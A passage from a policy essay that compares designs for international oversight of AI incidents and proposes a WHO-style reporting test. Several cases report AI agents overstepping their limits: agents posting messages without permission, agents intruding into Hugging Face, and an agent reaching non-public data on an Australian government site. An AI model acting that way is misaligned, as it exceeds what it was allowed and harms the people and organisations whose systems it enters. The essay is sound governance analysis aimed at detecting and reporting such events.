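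The nuclear record is less encouraging. Hatz describes the Baruch Plan, an American proposal after the Second World War to put dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to secure American dominance. One of the studies she reviews argues that the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other. Still, the Baruch Plan would have required countries to give up a technology, while Accascina's unit would need only a developer's consent.

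Tests also provide limited evidence of whether a model is dangerous. Small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's score, and a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Britain's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. These are serious problems for licensing models, but they matter less for detection, which starts with finding results that warrant a closer look.

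### Five designs and three cases

Governments could name one existing agency to lead on AI for the whole UN system at little expense. ITU is a plausible choice because it has experience with computer attacks. In April it could have passed the news of Mythos to hospitals and water companies within days. But it would have learned of the Hugging Face breach only when everyone else did, and it would presumably have left the chatbot cases to the WHO. The precedent of AIG is also discouraging. AIG's regulator specialized in savings banks and struggled with credit default swaps, and a telecommunications agency might struggle as much with delusional patients.

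A shared secretariat would put staff from the WHO, the ILO, UNESCO, the IMF and ITU in one office to compare the information they receive, much as GLEWS does for animal and human disease. It would have helped most with chatbots. A staff member assigned to read lawsuits and press reports could have asked the WHO about chatbots months before it published its update. The secretariat could also have sent the IMF's analysis of Mythos to health officials in May. But it would have had no earlier signals than those available to anyone who read the newspapers closely.

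A standing board modelled on the FSB would bring together national AI institutes, cybersecurity agencies and regulators. It would work under a charter instead of a treaty, so governments could set it up quickly. Members would bring knowledge that is not public. The American officials whom Anthropic warned about Mythos, for example, could have shared the news there. But the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve already sat on the FSB, and its chair apparently still got no early warning. Membership may therefore achieve little unless the charter obliges members to share what they know. A board could have done nothing about OpenAI's agents in early July, when apparently no government knew about them.

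The UN already has a scientific panel, which did its best work explaining the Hugging Face breach. It might have been the slowest of the five on chatbots, because it would have had to wait for researchers to publish.

A new agency with information rights would have the best chance of getting early signals. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a study of five security agreements, covers the closest precedents. The IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can both send inspectors. Even so, an opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and the IAEA then inspected and found Iran in breach of its obligations. Defectors exposed the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, which violated a treaty that had no inspectors.

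In both cases, insiders or opponents supplied the signal. Inspectors were useful afterwards because they could establish whether the accusation was true. An AI agency would therefore need a safe way for developers' employees to report concerns as much as a right of inspection, especially after OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms. With both in place, the agency could have asked every leading developer on July 16, the day Hugging Face announced the intrusion, whether the attacking agents were theirs. OpenAI worked out the answer on July 20, so a 24-hour deadline might have produced it three days sooner. The agency could also have asked chatbot companies for monthly counts of users in distress, and heard about Mythos while Anthropic was still testing it.

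| Design | Signal | Recognition | Sharing | Warning | Case where it helps most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead agency | Public news | Good only in its own field | Fair | Yes, within its remit | Mythos, by telling other sectors |
| Shared secretariat | Public news and the agencies' own reports | Good | Good among agencies | Through its members | Chatbots |
| Standing board | Members' confidential knowledge, if they offer it | Good | Good among members | Yes | Mythos, by telling other governments sooner |
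| Scientific panel | Published research | Strong | Public | Yes, but slow | Hugging Face, by explaining the causes |
| Agency with information rights | Developers' data and employees' tips | Depends on its staff | Limited by secrecy rules | Yes | Hugging Face, by asking developers directly |

The new agency would obtain the most information, but a secretariat could be set up without waiting for it. The delay over chatbots happened because no one had the job of assembling the public evidence.

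### An illustration: four questions for AI events

At a UN Security Council meeting on September 23, 2026, Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The health regulations suggest what one might look like. The test below is an illustration, not an existing proposal. It adapts the four questions that decide whether a government must notify the WHO:

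1. Could the event, or the ability or behaviour it reveals, seriously harm people or essential services?
2. Is it unusual or unexpected?
3. Could the same thing happen in other countries?
4. Is a government likely to restrict the AI system because of it?

As in the health regulations, answering yes to two of the questions requires a report. An "event" has to include test results, or the rule would apply only after someone was hurt. The developer tells its own government within 24 hours. The government has 48 hours to assess the event and another 24 to notify one international office, which passes the report to any agency the event concerns.

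| Event | Serious? | Unexpected? | Could spread? | Restrictions? | Report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit over a teenager's death, October 2024 | Doubtful, as one death with disputed causes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, by the US, for the WHO |
| Mythos's hacking ability, which US officials knew of by March 29, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the US by April 1, for the FSB, the IMF and the WHO |
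| Agent posts messages without permission, May 26, 2026 | No | Doubtful | Yes | No | Probably not |
| OpenAI opens a security incident, July 5, 2026 | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, by the US by July 9, for no existing agency |
| Chatbot update gives users everywhere the wrong date | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The test would have triggered a report in all three cases. The FSB would have heard of Mythos two weeks before its members discussed it, and the WHO would have had a report on chatbots about 17 months before its update. The office would not have known on July 9 that Hugging Face was the victim, because OpenAI didn't know either. But when Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, the office would have had both OpenAI's report and the announcement, four days before OpenAI connected the two.

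These answers benefit from hindsight, and the people answering at the time would have had reasons to say no. OpenAI's staff thought in June that the test did not need to stop. A developer facing a lawsuit would be unlikely to volunteer that its chatbot had contributed to a death. The office would therefore need a right like the WHO's to use unofficial sources, so that it could ask the question after hearing from a victim or an employee, or after reading a court filing. Developers might also need legal protection for what they report. The United States gives some protection from penalties to pilots who report their own mistakes to a NASA-run system.

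The update with the wrong date qualifies even though it is harmless. Most outbreaks never leave a district, but a popular chatbot is used almost everywhere, so for AI the answer to the third question is nearly always yes. Any unexpected event then has to be reported to the office, even if it is not serious. Suppose that one AI event in ten is serious, one in ten is unexpected, one in fifty is likely to bring restrictions, and nine in ten could recur abroad. If the answers are independent, about 19% of events qualify. The OECD's monitor adds between 10 and 30 entries a day, so the office would receive roughly 700 to 2,000 reports a year. If only one event in ten could spread, as might be true of diseases, about 3% would qualify, or 120 to 360 a year.

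Governments could drop the third question and require two yeses from the other three. Only 1.4% of events would then qualify, or 50 to 150 a year, but the stricter test would clearly have caught only Mythos, the one danger that its developer announced anyway. The lawsuit and OpenAI's July incident would each have had one firm yes and one doubtful yes. The looser test is better, provided the reports stay confidential and are quick to read. Two thousand reports a year is fewer than six a day, and the software the WHO used before SARS gave its analysts about 200 items a day to review. The monitor's entries come from the news, so developers' internal incidents would add to the total, but probably not enough to overwhelm a small office.

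A fourth event has since shown the drawback of having no such rule. In June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website that held health statistics and reached non-public material, according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026). The Australian prime minister announced the intrusion on September 23. Under such a rule, either government would have had to report it as soon as it knew, because the intrusion was unexpected and had crossed a border.

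### What governments would accept

The US government opposes even moving toward these proposals. In September, at the Security Council's first meeting on the safety of increasingly capable AI, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). President Trump would leave AI "exactly where it is" (Gold, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, 2026). The United States also did not join the twenty countries' appeal. China does not oppose oversight within the UN (The Irish Times, *Are global controls needed for AI?*, 2026), but nobody has tested whether it would let foreign inspectors into a Chinese laboratory.

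The companies that would have to report seem more open to international oversight than their government. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Security Council that the world needed fast, accurate systems for reporting AI incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for verification systems that would let states assess what frontier models can do. Their support has required no sacrifice from them so far. The same month, leading AI executives signed an agreement with Trump that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

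In Barbados on November 23, Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for AI risks, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). His term ends on December 31, so his successor will have to secure the agreement. At least one candidate to succeed him wanted the world to regulate AI much as it does nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

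Money is a smaller obstacle than it looks, even though the WHO and the ILO are losing staff and the UN is cutting costs through UN80, a reform programme Guterres began in 2025. Accascina thinks UN80 could create his testing unit. Salaries for 40 specialists, about as many as worked on AI safety at the European Commission's AI Office early this year, would come to $10 million a year at $250,000 each. The United States owes the WHO 28 times that. Computing would cost more, and the unit would have to compete for staff with AI companies, which can pay far more.

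Trade secrets are harder to deal with. Wasil and colleagues recount that the United States once rejected a plan to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention because inspections might expose companies' proprietary information. American AI companies have more to lose from such exposure. Ho and colleagues suggest that software could monitor large training runs without revealing what is in them. Incident reports reveal less than inspections because an office can learn that an agent escaped without learning how the company trained it.

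Governments that accept inspection can also change their minds. Russia halted American inspections of its nuclear forces in 2022 and suspended its participation in the New START treaty the following year. The United States withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, even though the IAEA had verified that Iran was complying. An AI agency that depended on Washington or Beijing could lose its access just as quickly.

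The twenty countries could start without either of them. Ho and colleagues point out that states close their airspace to flights from places without international safety certification, and suggest that states could restrict AI imports in the same way. A group that included Germany and Canada could require any developer selling in its markets to report the same events to all its members, under one set of secrecy rules. EU members would first have to reconcile this with the AI Act's confidentiality rules. The reporting requirement would cover ChatGPT, and Mythos once Anthropic offered it to customers in those countries. It would be hardest to enforce for a model that a company runs only in its own laboratory.
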